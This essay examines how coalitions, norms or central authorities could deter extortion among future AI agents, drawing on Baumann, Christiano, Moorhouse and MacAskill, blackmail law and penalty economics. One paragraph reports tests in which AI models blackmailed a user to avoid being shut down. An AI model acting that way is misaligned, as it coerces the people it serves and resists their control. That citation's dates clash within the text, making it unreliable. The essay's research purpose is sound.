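# Collective enforcement of prohibitions on extortion among future agents

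## Extortion among future agents and the case for stopping it together

Extortion is demanding a concession from someone by threatening to leave them worse off if they refuse. Criminal law punishes it almost everywhere, and the risk of prison deters most people. But criminal law may not reach powerful AI systems, or groups of people who act through them, that have different goals and share control of the long-term future. Some of these agents may find that the easiest way to gain resources is to threaten what others care about. Collective enforcement means that other agents act together to make this unprofitable, through a coalition, a shared norm or a central authority that punishes threateners.

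The literature on the problem is small and mostly theoretical. Part of it comes from researchers who worry about s-risks, the risks of future suffering on an astronomical scale. An agent could deliberately cause such suffering by carrying out a large enough threat.

### Alice, Bob and the button

The simplest case comes from Tobias Baumann's *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*. Alice and Bob each own $10,000, and each values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money, and pressing it would cost her $500. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

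Alice is the threatener and Bob is the target. Her threat is the conditional announcement, and she executes it if she presses the button after Bob refuses. The baseline for judging whether pressing it would harm Bob is the $10,000 he would have kept if Alice had left him alone.

| What happens | Alice ends with | Bob ends with |
|---|---|---|
| Bob pays | $11,000 | $9,000 |
| Alice makes no threat, or Bob refuses and she does nothing | $10,000 | $10,000 |
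| Bob refuses and Alice presses the button | $9,500 | $0 |

If Bob believes her, paying looks sensible, since $9,000 is better than nothing. But once he has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and brings her no money. The threat therefore works only if Bob thinks she would act against her immediate interest. She might do so because she has bound herself in advance, or because she wants a reputation that frightens the next target, as members of the mafia do in an example from Baumann's companion piece, *Factors of extortion scenarios*.

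Baumann reduces the payoffs to three ratios. Alice stands to gain $1,000 and lose $500, a ratio of 2. Bob loses $1,000 by paying and would lose a further $9,000 if she pressed the button, a ratio of about 0.11. The button does $10,000 of harm to Bob at a cost of $500 to Alice, a ratio of 20. As a rule of thumb, he suggests that extortion works well only when all three conditions hold: the first ratio is above 1, the second below 1 and the third above 1. If the button cost Alice $5,000, her ratio of gain to loss would fall to 0.2. If she demanded $9,000, Bob would have little reason to pay, because paying would be almost as bad as the button. Baumann's real-world example is the Cold War, in which each side could do the other enormous harm but neither could sensibly demand money under threat of a nuclear strike, because it had too much to lose from retaliation. He bases these thresholds on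 intuition rather than a model of how the players reason, but they help check whether a proposed remedy changes anything a threatener would care about.

Payoffs alone don't distinguish Alice's extortion of Bob from a sale, since both prefer the payment to the button, just as a buyer and a seller both prefer a deal to no deal. The difference is that a trade leaves both parties better off than their baseline, while Alice's offer leaves Bob worse off than his whether he pays or is ruined. Baumann concedes that the notion of a baseline is vague, and this vagueness causes much of the difficulty in defining the offence. He also distinguishes extortion from retaliation, which is harm that one agent does in response to another's harmful or uncooperative act. A prosecutor who threatens an extortionist with prison is retaliating in this sense, so a workable prohibition can't simply forbid threats.

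### Why the larger side cannot copy the threat

One line of argument implies that a group that starts out with most of the resources need not worry about any of this. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Paul Christiano (2019) considers the claim that for any strategy an unaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers did not intend) could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much influence. The name comes from a proof in game theory that a player in certain symmetric games cannot be doomed to lose, because he could adopt his opponent's winning strategy. Christiano assumed the claim for the sake of argument and did not present it as an established fact.

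Suppose any group of agents could copy the strategy of another group with equal resources and gain about as much influence. If agents with one set of values hold 99% of the world's resources and agents with another hold 1%, the majority could divide into ninety-nine groups, each with the same resources as the minority, and each group could copy whatever the minority does. By symmetry, each should end up with about 1% of the influence, and the majority as a whole with about 99%. Agents would not gain influence for their values merely by being more ruthless.

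Threats break the symmetry by favouring the side with less to lose. In a case that Christiano discusses, 99% of the world consists of X-agents and 1% of Y-agents, and the Y-agents threaten to destroy the world unless the two sides split it evenly. If each side values the world in proportion to the share it controls, all three of Baumann's ratios favour the threat. The Y-agents stand to gain 49 points and to lose 1. The X-agents would give up 49 points to save the remaining 50, so the second ratio is just under 1. If the world were destroyed, the X-agents would lose 99 times as much as the Y-agents would. If the X-agents instead threatened to destroy the world unless the Y-agents handed over their 1%, they would be risking 99 points to gain 1, and the Y-agents would have no reason to comply because they would end with nothing either way.

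Wei Dai, one of Christiano's main critics on this point, stated the general objection in an online exchange that opens with the words *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*. The symmetry argument requires a zero-sum game, in which one side's loss is always the other's gain, and the game is not zero-sum if someone can destroy the world. Negotiation may well be easy, and the threat may never be carried out, but a party that can credibly make it has an advantage that the others cannot copy.

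Christiano replies to the 99-to-1 case that the majority can stop the minority instead of copying it. With ninety-nine times the resources, the X-agents should be able to prevent the Y-agents from destroying anything. That seems right if the threatener is small, visible and dependent on equipment that others can seize. It is less convincing if destruction takes far fewer resources than defence, or if the threatener can do the damage with only its own property. The reply also assumes that the 99% act as one. If the majority is dozens of groups that want different things, each would like the threat stopped but would prefer that another group used its resources to stop it, so the reply works only if the groups can act together.

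### What executed threats could cost

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill make the fullest case for treating this as a priority in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay for Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. They see trade as a reason to hope that the future could go very well even if people never agree about what is good. For example, a group with ordinary tastes could make its utopia in the Milky Way and leave the other reachable galaxies to a minority of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible. Both groups would get nearly everything they wanted.

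Threats could undo this. In the essay's example, Bob cares a lot about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not, so Alice threatens to mistreat a great many of them unless Bob gives her resources. Whether Bob gives in or refuses, he will probably judge the world worse than it would have been without Alice. Alice's threat is a value-destroying threat, which means a threat to bring about something that is bad by the target's values, regardless of whose property the threatener uses.

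To show that executing even a few threats could do serious damage, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that executed threats use up 1% of all resources. If bads weigh as much as goods, even worst-case threats lower the value of the future by only 2%. If bads weigh 100 times as much, the future is worse than nothing. Let s be the share of resources that goes into executed threats and w the weight of a bad relative to a good. The future is then worth (1 − s) − ws of its value without threats. With s at 1%, that is 0.99 − 0.01, or 98%, when w is 1, and 0.99 − 1.00, or −1%, when w is 100.

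At intermediate weights, the loss is smaller but still heavy. In the introduction to *Better Futures* (2025), the series to which the essay belongs, MacAskill tentatively estimates that bads like suffering deserve 4 to 10 times as much weight. At those weights, spending 1% of resources on executed threats would reduce the future's value by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the share would have to reach 9% to 20% before the whole future was worth nothing. The 1% figure is only illustrative. Moorhouse and MacAskill don't estimate how many threats anyone would carry out, and they say they have not dug into the issue much.

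The share might be close to zero if agents can predict each other perfectly. A threatener would either foresee that the target will give in, and not need to execute the threat, or foresee a refusal, and not make the threat. Baumann raises this possibility as a question in *Research priorities for preventing threats*. A reader's comment under the piece points out that a threatener can refuse to consider how the target reasons and commit to the threat regardless. If the target has also committed to refusing, without considering how the threatener reasons, the threatener executes the threat.

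How bad executed threats would be depends on the values in question. Moorhouse and MacAskill think a mostly great future, one with at least half the value of the best that humanity could feasibly reach, is still likely even if threats are carried out to a small extent, provided that value has an upper limit, goods and bads are added into a single total, and bads do not weigh much more than goods. They think it is unlikely on views that weigh bads heavily, or that count them separately so that no amount of good makes up for them. Without threats, trade and compromise would fail only linear views, on which every additional galaxy is worth as much as the last. They conclude that people should try hard to prevent value-destroying threats even if prevention requires sacrifices.

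Extortion can change who owns the future even if nobody carries out a threat. In one example, Bob and Alice start with equal money, and after he makes a single payment, she holds 55% and he holds 45%. An agent's extortability is how much others can extract from it in this way, which depends on what it values and how it responds. An agent that cares about suffering wherever it occurs can be extorted by anyone able to cause some, while an agent that cares only about its own territory can be extorted only by those who can reach it. If the first agent keeps paying, its values lose influence for reasons unrelated to their merit, and agents that stop caring about things others can threaten gain an advantage. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that people with the correct moral view may be less willing to make threats themselves, so they could lose most of their resources without a single threat being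 carried out. This is a selection pressure on values, though the essay does not supply the model needed to determine how strong it would be.

### AI agents and the three remedies

Engineering research on AI agents has reached the same problem. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) list coercion and extortion as one form of conflict, which they define as the failure of agents with different goals to cooperate. They point out that aligning each agent with its own user does not prevent this if the users' interests diverge. They also list threats and extortion under commitment and trust. The ability to make binding commitments lets agents make trades they would otherwise miss, but Alice needs the same ability to make Bob believe in the button. The directions they propose include limits on the power to make commitments and "institutions and normative infrastructure"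 for agents.

In simulations published in 2025, models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). Fortune (2025) reported a rate of 96% for both Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a test that left the model little choice except to accept replacement or make a threat. *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters* (2026) found rates between 0% and 28% for seven smaller models in the same scenario. Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* stated in 2025 that the company had seen no evidence of such behaviour in actual deployments.

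Baumann's writings discuss all three collective remedies. In a coalition, potential targets pledge to help each other and to punish whoever threatens a member, which raises what a threatener stands to lose. A shared norm could protect more agents. Baumann distinguishes disapproval of a particular threat from disapproval of extortion as a method, and thinks the second may be especially valuable because it protects agents with rare values, whose losses most bystanders wouldn't care about. A central authority would punish extortion, as criminal law does now. Baumann thinks the law is plausibly the most important barrier to extortion in present society, but he leaves open how anyone could punish agents in a world transformed by powerful AI.

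Most agents should want some arrangement of this kind, since extortion destroys more than it creates. But Baumann says this argument holds for an agent that is unsure whether it will be a threatener or a target in future conflicts, and may fail for one that is confident it will only ever make threats. The Y-agents, who have 1% of the world and a means of destroying all of it, would give up their best source of leverage by joining. An agent that joined while it was weak might also want to leave once it was strong.

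Moorhouse and MacAskill have a similar worry. It is not obvious to them that a legal system that reliably prevented these threats would be mutually agreeable and stable, so the danger would not be confined to a lawless future. Part of their evidence is that existing laws on extortion, blackmail and duress do not rule out value-destroying threats, which suggests to them that an objective line may be very hard to draw. This is weak evidence, because legislators have seldom had to deal with anyone who could make such threats on a large scale.

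## Deciding which threats to prohibit

A rule against extortion must allow some threats, such as a seller's threat to walk away from a deal or a prosecutor's threat of prison. Lawyers and philosophers have tried for decades to explain how these differ from extortion, mostly by debating blackmail, the kind of extortion in which the threatened act would be lawful without the demand.

### The blackmail paradox

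Suppose Brian learns that Victor is having an affair. Brian may lawfully tell Victor's wife, and he may lawfully ask Victor for money. But if he asks Victor for $100 not to tell her, he commits a crime, even if Victor thinks it's a good deal and pays at once. Block and McGee, in *Blackmail and "Economic" Analysis*, describe blackmail as a crime that combines two plainly legal acts.

A law can consistently prohibit a combination of acts that are each legal. Drinking and driving are both legal, but driving after drinking is a crime because the combination is dangerous in a way that neither act is alone. It is harder to say what the combination adds in blackmail, or even whether it harms Victor. Robinson, Cahill and Bartels point out in *Competing Theories of Blackmail* that Brian was free to tell the wife without asking Victor first, so the demand arguably gives Victor an option he would otherwise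 lack. That holds only if Brian would otherwise have told her. If he would have kept quiet, the demand leaves Victor $100 poorer.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that the law may forbid unproductive exchanges. An exchange is unproductive if it meets two conditions: the buyer would be no worse off if the seller had nothing to do with him, and the buyer gets only relief from something that would not threaten him if nobody could sell such relief. Paying a neighbour not to put up an ugly building is productive if he really wants to build it, but unproductive if he drew up the plans only to be paid for dropping them. The hard case for Nozick is an enemy who demands money to keep a secret he would happily reveal for nothing. The payment buys relief from a danger that existed anyway, so it looks productive, yet most people would call the demand blackmail.

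Economists consider how people other than Brian and Victor would behave if blackmail were legal. In his lecture *Blackmail* (1988), which Robinson and colleagues summarise, Coase objected that blackmailers use resources to collect information and then to bargain over keeping it secret. Ginsburg and Shechtman likewise argued that people would spend money digging up embarrassing facts in the hope of selling their silence. Landes and Posner worried that blackmailers who acted as private police would fabricate evidence and entrap people. They also saw a possible benefit in that blackmail could partly serve as a fine, since an offender should be willing to pay a blackmailer as much as the legal penalty would cost him.

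Some blackmailers learn secrets by chance, so discouraging people from digging for secrets is no reason to ban their threats. Suppose Brian and Victor work for an anti-smoking charity, and Brian happens to see Victor with a cigar in a restaurant. He demands $1,000 not to tell the head of the charity, who would fire Victor. Shavell (1993) argues in *An Economic Analysis of Threats and Their Illegality* that a ban would still let people act freely without fear of having to pay to keep lawful but embarrassing facts secret. If chance witnesses could charge for silence, people would take excessive precautions or give up harmless pleasures. This is a good reason to have some law against blackmail, but economists seldom say which threats it should cover. Joseph Isenbergh is an exception. He would let people sell silence about lawful secrets only to those they already had dealings with, because a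 stranger is more likely to have gone looking for the secret. He would rather make the bargains he rejects unenforceable than punish them.

James Lindgren argues that a blackmailer bargains with leverage that belongs to someone else. If Brian demands money to keep Victor's affair secret, he is profiting from Victor's wife's interest in knowing about it. Brian may threaten to sue if Victor damages his car, because that claim is Brian's own. But suppose Brian discovers that a fellow factory worker drinks, and management has a zero-tolerance policy and would fire the man. Brian threatens to tell management unless the man comes to work sober, enters treatment and gives money to a charity that fights alcohol abuse. Robinson and colleagues count this as blackmail under Lindgren's theory, because Brian is using the employer's leverage for something the employer would not want, although he seems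 to be behaving decently.

Joel Feinberg also bases his test on duties owed to others. He would punish a threat only if the law could properly forbid or require the threatened act. He accepts that this would make it legal to demand money for silence about an affair, which most people consider a standard case of blackmail.

George Fletcher thinks blackmail is wrong because it gives the blackmailer dominance over the victim. If Brian demands money to keep quiet about Victor's affair, he still knows about the affair after Victor pays, so he can come back next month and ask for more. The best counterexample is a threat that the blackmailer can't repeat. In this case, Brian photographs his neighbour Victor having sex at home and threatens to post the pictures online unless Victor cuts down a tree that Brian dislikes. He promises to hand over the negatives and the only copy once the tree is gone.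 Brian would then have no further hold over Victor, but the threat is still outrageous.

Mitchell Berman treats the demand as evidence of motive. If Brian thought Victor's wife ought to know, he would tell her. His willingness to take money instead suggests that if he does tell her, he will do it knowing that it hurts Victor and without a good reason. Berman holds that such a disclosure is wrong even though it is legal, so threatening it is wrong too, which resolves the paradox. Leo Katz has a similar view but would excuse trivial demands. The hardest case for both is a banker who is in love with a borrower's wife. The borrower has missed several mortgage payments, and the banker may either refinance the loan or impose a penalty. He demands the penalty and threatens to foreclose if it isn't paid, because he hopes the wife will leave. The case is hard because the bank is entitled to the money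 even though the banker's motive is terrible.

Murray Rothbard and Walter Block conclude that blackmail should be legal. Rothbard describes it as payment for the service of not publicising information about someone. Libertarians of this kind object to punishing threats of lawful acts, but can consistently punish threats of violence or theft. However, their position allows someone to make himself a nuisance by lawful means solely so that others will pay him to refrain, as in Nozick's example of the neighbour.

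### What lay people think

Most of these writers appeal to moral intuitions they assume everyone shares, but none of them had tested that assumption. Robinson and colleagues recruited 129 people, with an average age of 25, and gave each of them eleven stories about Brian and Victor. Participants first answered questions about the features that matter to each theory, such as whether Brian could repeat his demand. They then rated whether Brian deserved any criminal liability, from −3 (definitely not) to +3 (definitely).

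| Brian's threat | Average rating | Theorists who would have decided otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Pay $1,000 or I report your killing | 2.5 | None |
| Cut down your tree or I post sexual photographs | 2.3 | Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay $500 or I reveal that you cheated in the police exam | 1.6 | Fletcher |
| Pay $1 or I report your killing | 1.5 | Katz, Fletcher |
| Pay $10,000 or I reveal that your bakery uses cake mix | 1.3 | Feinberg |
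| Pay $1,000 or I report your smoking | 0.7 | Feinberg, Fletcher, Isenbergh |
| Pay my costs or I publish a damaging biography | 0.2 | No clear verdict |
| Pay the bank's penalty or I foreclose | −0.5 | Berman, Katz |
| Withdraw your police application or I reveal that you cheated | −1.1 | Feinberg, Lindgren, Isenbergh |
| Come to work sober or I report your drinking | −1.6 | Lindgren |
| Pay for my car repairs or I sue | −2.5 | None |

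Participants split on the biography. In the other ten cases, Berman's theory matched nine verdicts, Katz's and Lindgren's matched eight each, Feinberg's and Isenbergh's seven each, and Fletcher's six. Only the Model Penal Code matched all ten. The Code is a template for state legislatures, and 19 of the 52 American jurisdictions follow its approach. It forbids several kinds of threat, including threats to commit a crime, accuse someone of one or expose a damaging secret. It excuses a person who threatens to expose a true secret only to make the other behave "in a way reasonably related to the circumstances", for example by putting right a wrong. Brian may therefore threaten to reveal the exam cheating to keep Victor out of the police, but not to collect $500.

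All the theories' scores are slightly inflated. The killing with the $1,000 demand and the car repairs were screening questions, and Robinson and colleagues dropped the 35 people who gave the "wrong" answer to either, so every theory started with two points. The screening also removed anyone who sincerely thinks blackmail should be legal. The researchers suspect that most of the 35 were confused or answering at random, because as a group they gave no clear verdict on most of the other stories, and only one participant would have left Brian unpunished in all eleven.

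A more useful finding for drafting a rule is that participants were readier to punish Brian the more harm they thought disclosure would do (a median correlation of 0.41). The size of the demand (0.01) and the wrongfulness of Victor's conduct (0.06) made almost no difference. Robinson and colleagues therefore propose an offence that centres on harm. Under their draft, a person commits criminal coercion by demanding money or something else of value in return for not doing an act that he intends or knows would harm another person. Harm may include injury, financial loss and substantial psychological stress. The draft exempts someone who believes the demand is justified as a way to advance a legitimate legal or societal interest.

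### The baseline

The draft still needs a baseline for deciding what counts as harm. Suppose Alice has pumped water to Bob's farm for years. The farm earns $100 a day with the water and $40 without it. Alice now says she will turn off the pump unless Bob pays her $30 a day. If the baseline is last year, she is threatening him with a loss of $60 a day. If the baseline is a world in which they have no dealings, she is offering him a gain of $60 a day for $30. The payoffs are the same under both baselines, and each party has a reason to argue for the one that favors it.

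In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann suggests that the baseline, which he calls the default, might be "what you would have done if you were just maximizing your own utility". It would then be extortion to demand resources by threatening to leave the target worse off than that baseline, which is the right answer for Alice's button.

This default works badly for hard bargaining. Say Alice has a machine that is worth $50 to her, and Bob offers $80. If that were Bob's final offer, an agent that simply maximised its own utility would accept it. If Alice threatens to walk away unless Bob pays $90, she is threatening to leave him worse off than he would be under her self-interested default. The definition, applied strictly, therefore makes her an extortionist, even though carrying out the threat would leave Bob no worse off than if he had never met her.

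It also gives cruel agents an advantage. If Alice enjoys making animals suffer, then making them suffer is her default, and a payment from Bob to stop her counts as trade. The same payment counts as extortion if she does it only to be paid for stopping, even though the animals suffer in both cases.

Retaliation has to be considered separately from extortion, because it also involves threatening to make someone worse off. Baumann thinks people accept retaliation more for practical reasons than fundamental ones. Extortion is bad for most agents, whereas the possibility of retaliation helps keep them cooperative. He gives the example of laws that punish people who fail to help in an emergency. Such a law technically extorts help from a pure egoist, who would not help by default, but most people have reason to support it. He suggests that what matters may be whether the average agent is better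 or worse off than in a world without the practice.

Judging a general practice is better than judging a particular threat, because agents can discuss a practice before they know which side they will be on. But this approach requires them to agree on who the average agent is and what the world would look like without the practice.

### Five threats under the candidate rules

The rules come apart when applied to five cases:

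- **Property:** Alice threatens to press the button that destroys Bob's money.
- **Secret:** Brian, who found out by chance, threatens to reveal Victor's affair.
- **Walking away:** Alice refuses to sell Bob the machine for less than $90.
- **Own territory:** Alice threatens to fill land she owns with miserable animals unless Bob, who can't bear the thought, pays her. She has no other reason to do it.
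- **Polluter:** An enforcer tells a factory owner to stop poisoning his neighbours' river or pay a fine.

Several of the verdicts are extrapolations, since most of the theorists were thinking only of blackmail between humans. Each verdict is based only on the rule itself and any other criminal laws it refers to.

| Rule | Property | Secret | Walking away | Own territory | Polluter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
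| Nozick: unproductive exchange | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless Brian would have told anyway | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless there is an exception for wrongdoing |
| Lindgren: others' leverage | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the enforcer acts for the neighbours |
| Economists: wasted resources | Prohibited | Prohibited on Shavell's argument | Allowed | Prohibited | Allowed |
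| Fletcher: dominance | Prohibited, as Alice keeps the button | Prohibited | Unclear if Bob has no other supplier | Prohibited | Allowed, as the threat ends with the pollution |
| Berman: wrongful motive | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed | Depends on whether the act wrongs Bob | Allowed |
| Rothbard and Block: legal blackmail | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if pollution violates property rights |
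| Model Penal Code | Prohibited | Prohibited | Allowed | Allowed, unless the act is a crime | Allowed |
| Baumann: self-interested default | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless Brian would have told anyway | Prohibited on a strict reading | Prohibited | Allowed as retaliation |
| Baumann: average agent | Prohibited | Probably prohibited | Allowed | Depends on what most agents value | Allowed |

Lindgren's odd result for the button is a weak criticism of his theory among humans, because the law against destroying property already covers the case and he was explaining something else. But it shows how much these theories assume. The Model Penal Code fits human intuitions so well partly because it can refer to a whole criminal code and to shared ideas about which secrets bring a person "hatred, contempt or ridicule". Agents with no common history might have neither. Lindgren's rule works only if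 they agree about who is entitled to information, and Feinberg's only if they agree about duties.

The libertarian rule requires less agreement, since agents that disagree about nearly everything might still agree on borders. A rule against threatening to cross them would deal with Alice's button. I expect any workable arrangement to include borders, but they would not help Bob with the animals.

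Berman's rule requires shared standards of wrongful conduct and a way to infer motives. Among humans, an offer to keep quiet for money is good evidence that the speaker has no better reason to talk, because people seldom gain much by exposing a stranger's affair. The inference is weaker for an unfamiliar agent, because its willingness to take payment for not doing something shows only that it prefers the payment. It might still have had excellent reasons for the act.

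Fletcher's rule relies on few customs, since agents don't need to know much about morality to ask whether a threatener could repeat a demand. But agents of very different sizes will always be able to make repeated demands of one another, and the rule gives no clear way to distinguish a dominant supplier from an extortionist. The economists' approach also works fairly well for agents with different values. They can count the energy and material that go into making threats and defending against them, even if they disagree about what the resources are for. That gives them a reason to want a prohibition, but not a way to decide which threats it should cover.

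### Whether a neutral rule could cover value-destroying threats

The threat to fill one's own territory matters most for the long-term future, and human law handles it worst. In the Forethought essay on trade and compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill note that threatening to commit a crime is often itself a crime, that duress covers contracts someone enters with no reasonable alternative, and that blackmail typically involves a threat of harm or damage to the victim. A value-destroying threat of this kind can fall outside all three categories, because the threatener need not touch the victim or their property, reveal anything about them or do anything illegal.

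Human law covers some of these threats indirectly. Where cruelty to animals is a crime, for example, the Model Penal Code would cover a threat to commit it, because that is a threat to commit a crime. Future agents could do the same by agreeing on a list of things that nobody may create. This would work for things that nearly everyone abhors, but it would leave out rare values, and a long list has its own drawbacks. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that under majority rule, most people could ban things that matter little to them but a great deal to a minority. If the list instead included anything that any agent abhorred, agents could block more of what their neighbours create by abhorring more things.

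It seems better to prohibit the threat rather than the act. But such a prohibition could also cover the moral trades that Moorhouse and MacAskill hope will make the future go well, such as paying to free a caged bird or buying a plot of Amazonian land to save it from deforestation. Suppose one landowner would clear his forest to raise cattle, and another would clear hers only because a conservationist might pay her to stop. Both offer to keep the trees in exchange for payment, and both will cut them down if the conservationist refuses, but only the second is creating the danger in order to be paid to remove it.

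Nozick's two conditions distinguish these landowners without requiring a judgment about the value of forests. Adapted to value-destroying threats, the rule would forbid an agent to demand a concession by threatening an act that meets both conditions. First, the act would leave the target worse off, by the target's own values, than if the agent had no dealings with the target. Second, the agent would not do the act without the prospect of a concession. Alice's threat about the animals meets both conditions. Her refusal to sell the machine for $80 does not meet the first, because Bob is no worse off than if she had never offered it. The cattle farmer does not meet the second, because the farmer would act even without the prospect of a concession.

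The rule as it stands would forbid the enforcer's threat to fine the factory owner, because the owner would be better off without the enforcer, and the enforcer would have no reason to impose fines if they never changed anyone's behaviour. (Whether an agent that refuses to give in to threats would heed a penalty is a separate problem.) An exemption for penalties against breaking the rule itself is also neutral, since it refers to nothing outside the rule. But an exemption for penalties against polluters requires a separate agreement that pollution is wrong. Without one, an agent could declare any conduct it disliked to be pollution and call its extortion enforcement.

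Some pressure would stay lawful, because an agent that truly enjoys what Bob abhors could keep doing it and offer to stop in return for payment. Worse, agents might acquire such tastes, or create successors that have them, because doing so would be profitable. The rule could judge an agent by the values it had before it saw a chance to profit, but someone would have to find out what those were. An agent might also start building something he abhors and wait for Bob to make an offer, without ever making a demand. The rule would therefore have to cover acts done in the hope of payment as well as explicit threats.

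Threats to withhold something good would also remain legal. Alice could stop protecting a species that Bob loves, or refuse to create something he values that she could easily make. Moorhouse and MacAskill find these threats less worrying, because an agent can generally get more leverage from the same resources by causing a specific harm than by withholding a good. That seems right for agents that weigh suffering heavily, but it is less reassuring for an agent that mainly wants good things to exist and depends on others to make them.

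Nozick's conditions draw an objective line without ranking anyone's values, which suggests that such a line is easier to word than Moorhouse and MacAskill feared. Applying it requires finding out what an agent would have done if nobody could have offered it anything to stop. This is hard with humans but may be easier with agents whose source code others can inspect.

Agents may find it harder to agree on a prohibition than to define one, because a neutral rule does not benefit everyone equally. An agent that cares only about its own territory would gain much less than Bob from a ban on value-destroying threats. If most agents are like that, the ban could fail Baumann's test of what is good for the average agent, and Bob would have to offer the others something in return for their support.

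## Calculating the penalty that makes a threat unprofitable

Economists usually assume, as Becker (1974) does in *Crime and Punishment*, that a person commits an offence if he expects to gain more from it than from using his time and resources in some other way. We can use this assumption to calculate the minimum penalty that would deter Alice, who threatens to destroy Bob's $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000.

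Let p be the probability that Bob gives in, D the demand, and C what it costs Alice to execute the threat. An enforcer imposes a penalty F with probability q. Suppose that Alice always executes the threat if Bob refuses, and that she risks the same penalty whether he pays or not. She gains D with probability p, loses C with probability 1 − p, and loses F with probability q. The threat fails to pay when

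pD − (1 − p)C − qF < 0

or, solving for the penalty, when F is greater than [pD − (1 − p)C] / q.

Pressing the button costs Alice $500. If Bob gives in 80% of the time, her threat is worth 0.8 × $1,000 − 0.2 × $500, or $700, on average without enforcement. If the enforcer penalises half of all threateners, the penalty must exceed $1,400 to make the threat unprofitable. If Alice has only $1,000 to lose, the enforcer must penalise more than 70% of threateners.

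Becker compares committing the offense with the offender's next best option, which may be worth more than nothing. If the threat would cost Alice $200 of future trade with Bob, it is worth only $500 to her, so a penalty above $1,000 is enough. The required penalty also depends on p, which Bob can lower by refusing more often.

### Choosing between a heavy penalty and a likely one

Only the product of q and F appears in the condition, so a heavier penalty can make up for a less likely one. Stigler (1974), in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, gives the example of a $1,000 fine with a 10% chance of conviction, which deters as much as a $100 fine that is certain. Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in their survey *law, public enforcement of*, explain that Becker favoured the largest possible fine because it lets the enforcer spend less on catching people. A $10,000 fine would take everything Alice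 owns and deter her if she had just over a 7% chance of paying it.

This works less well for people. In a review, Durlauf and Nagin tentatively conclude that moving money from long prison sentences to policing would probably reduce crime. How far the finding applies to other agents depends on how they treat risk and delay. Alice values every dollar equally, so she cares only about the expected penalty. A small chance of a large fine would deter an agent that dislikes risk more than a large chance of a small fine with the same expected penalty.

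Punishing the innocent also weakens deterrence, as Stigler points out. If agents that make no threats still suffer the penalty 10% of the time, Alice's threat raises her risk by only 40 percentage points, from 10% to 50%. The penalty must then exceed $1,750.

Setting the penalty only just above the minimum would be unwise. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Public Law Enforcement and Criminal Law*, describes an act that brings the offender $1,000 and does $1,000,000 of harm. If a court sets the fine equal to his gain but estimates that gain at $950, he comes out $50 ahead and has a reason to do it again. An enforcer could similarly underestimate how often Bob gives in. If he gives in 90% of the time instead of 80%, Alice's threat is worth $850, and a fine of $1,500 at q = 0.5 no longer deters her.

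The standard formula sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of punishment. Bob's expected loss is 0.8 × $1,000 + 0.2 × $10,000, or $2,800, so the formula gives a fine of $5,600, four times the minimum. The formula was originally designed to allow acts that benefit the person doing them more than they harm others. That purpose hardly applies to extortion, but the formula gives a good margin for error.

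Basing the penalty on the victim's loss is harder when the loss isn't money. If Alice threatens to make animals suffer, someone would have to judge how bad that is by Bob's values and then find a penalty that is equally bad by Alice's. The deterrence condition avoids this because every term in it, apart from the probabilities, is a gain or loss to Alice. An enforcer could therefore estimate the minimum penalty that would deter her and multiply it by some agreed factor, without deciding how bad the suffering is.

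The penalty should also rise with the demand. Stigler observes that a thief who would lose his hand for taking $5 might as well take $5,000. If Alice demanded $2,000 and Bob were still 80% likely to pay, her threat would be worth $1,500 and the penalty would have to exceed $3,000. Another reason to scale the penalty with the demand is that the risk of punishment accumulates with repeated offences. An agent with a 50% chance of punishment for each threat has an 87.5% chance of being punished at least once over three threats. Stigler infers that criminals have a strong incentive to make a few attempts at very large sums.

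### How penalties change Baumann's ratios

The three ratios in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* come from the same payoffs. If L is the $10,000 that Bob loses when Alice presses the button, the ratios are D / C = 2, D / (L − D) ≈ 0.11 and L / C = 20.

Without a penalty, Alice's threat is profitable if p is greater than C / (C + D), which is one third. This threshold equals 1 / (1 + r), where r is the first ratio, so Baumann's rule of thumb that r should be above 1 tests whether the threat would be profitable against a target who gives in half the time. The other two ratios don't appear in the condition, but they affect p. Bob is more likely to give in if the demand is small compared with the harm, and if he believes that Alice would harm him despite the cost to herself.

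An expected penalty of $700 reduces Alice's possible gain to $300 and raises her possible loss to $1,200. The ratio of gain to loss falls from 2 to 0.25, and the threat is profitable only if Bob gives in more than 80% of the time.

Bob could try to penalize Alice himself. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann gives him a second button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If Bob is certain to use it after she presses hers, executing the threat costs her $2,500. The first ratio falls to 0.4 and the third to 4.4, but if Bob still gives in 80% of the time, the threat has an expected value of $300 for Alice. A first ratio below 1 therefore doesn't guarantee that a threat is unprofitable if the target is likely enough to give in. Bob's button also makes refusal more expensive for him, which a penalty imposed by someone else would not.

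### Separate penalties for threatening and executing

A prohibition could have one penalty, T, for making a threat and an additional one, E, for executing it. The condition then becomes

pD − (1 − p)(C + qE) − qT < 0.

With the same numbers as before, and q at 0.5 for both penalties, this becomes 700 − 0.1E − 0.5T < 0. If only one penalty is used, it must exceed $1,400 for threatening or $7,000 for executing, because only one threat in five ends with Alice pressing the button. Shavell makes the general point that an offender needs fewer assets to be deterred by a penalty for a dangerous act than by a penalty for the harm it may cause. If an act has a 10% chance of doing $1,000 of harm, a fine of $100 for every such act deters as well as a fine of $1,000 each time the harm occurs.

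That suggests putting the whole penalty on the threat, but then Alice faces no further penalty for carrying it out if Bob refuses. Marginal deterrence means discouraging the worse of two offences by punishing it more heavily. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, a kidnapper who already faces the maximum sentence risks no further punishment by killing his victim.

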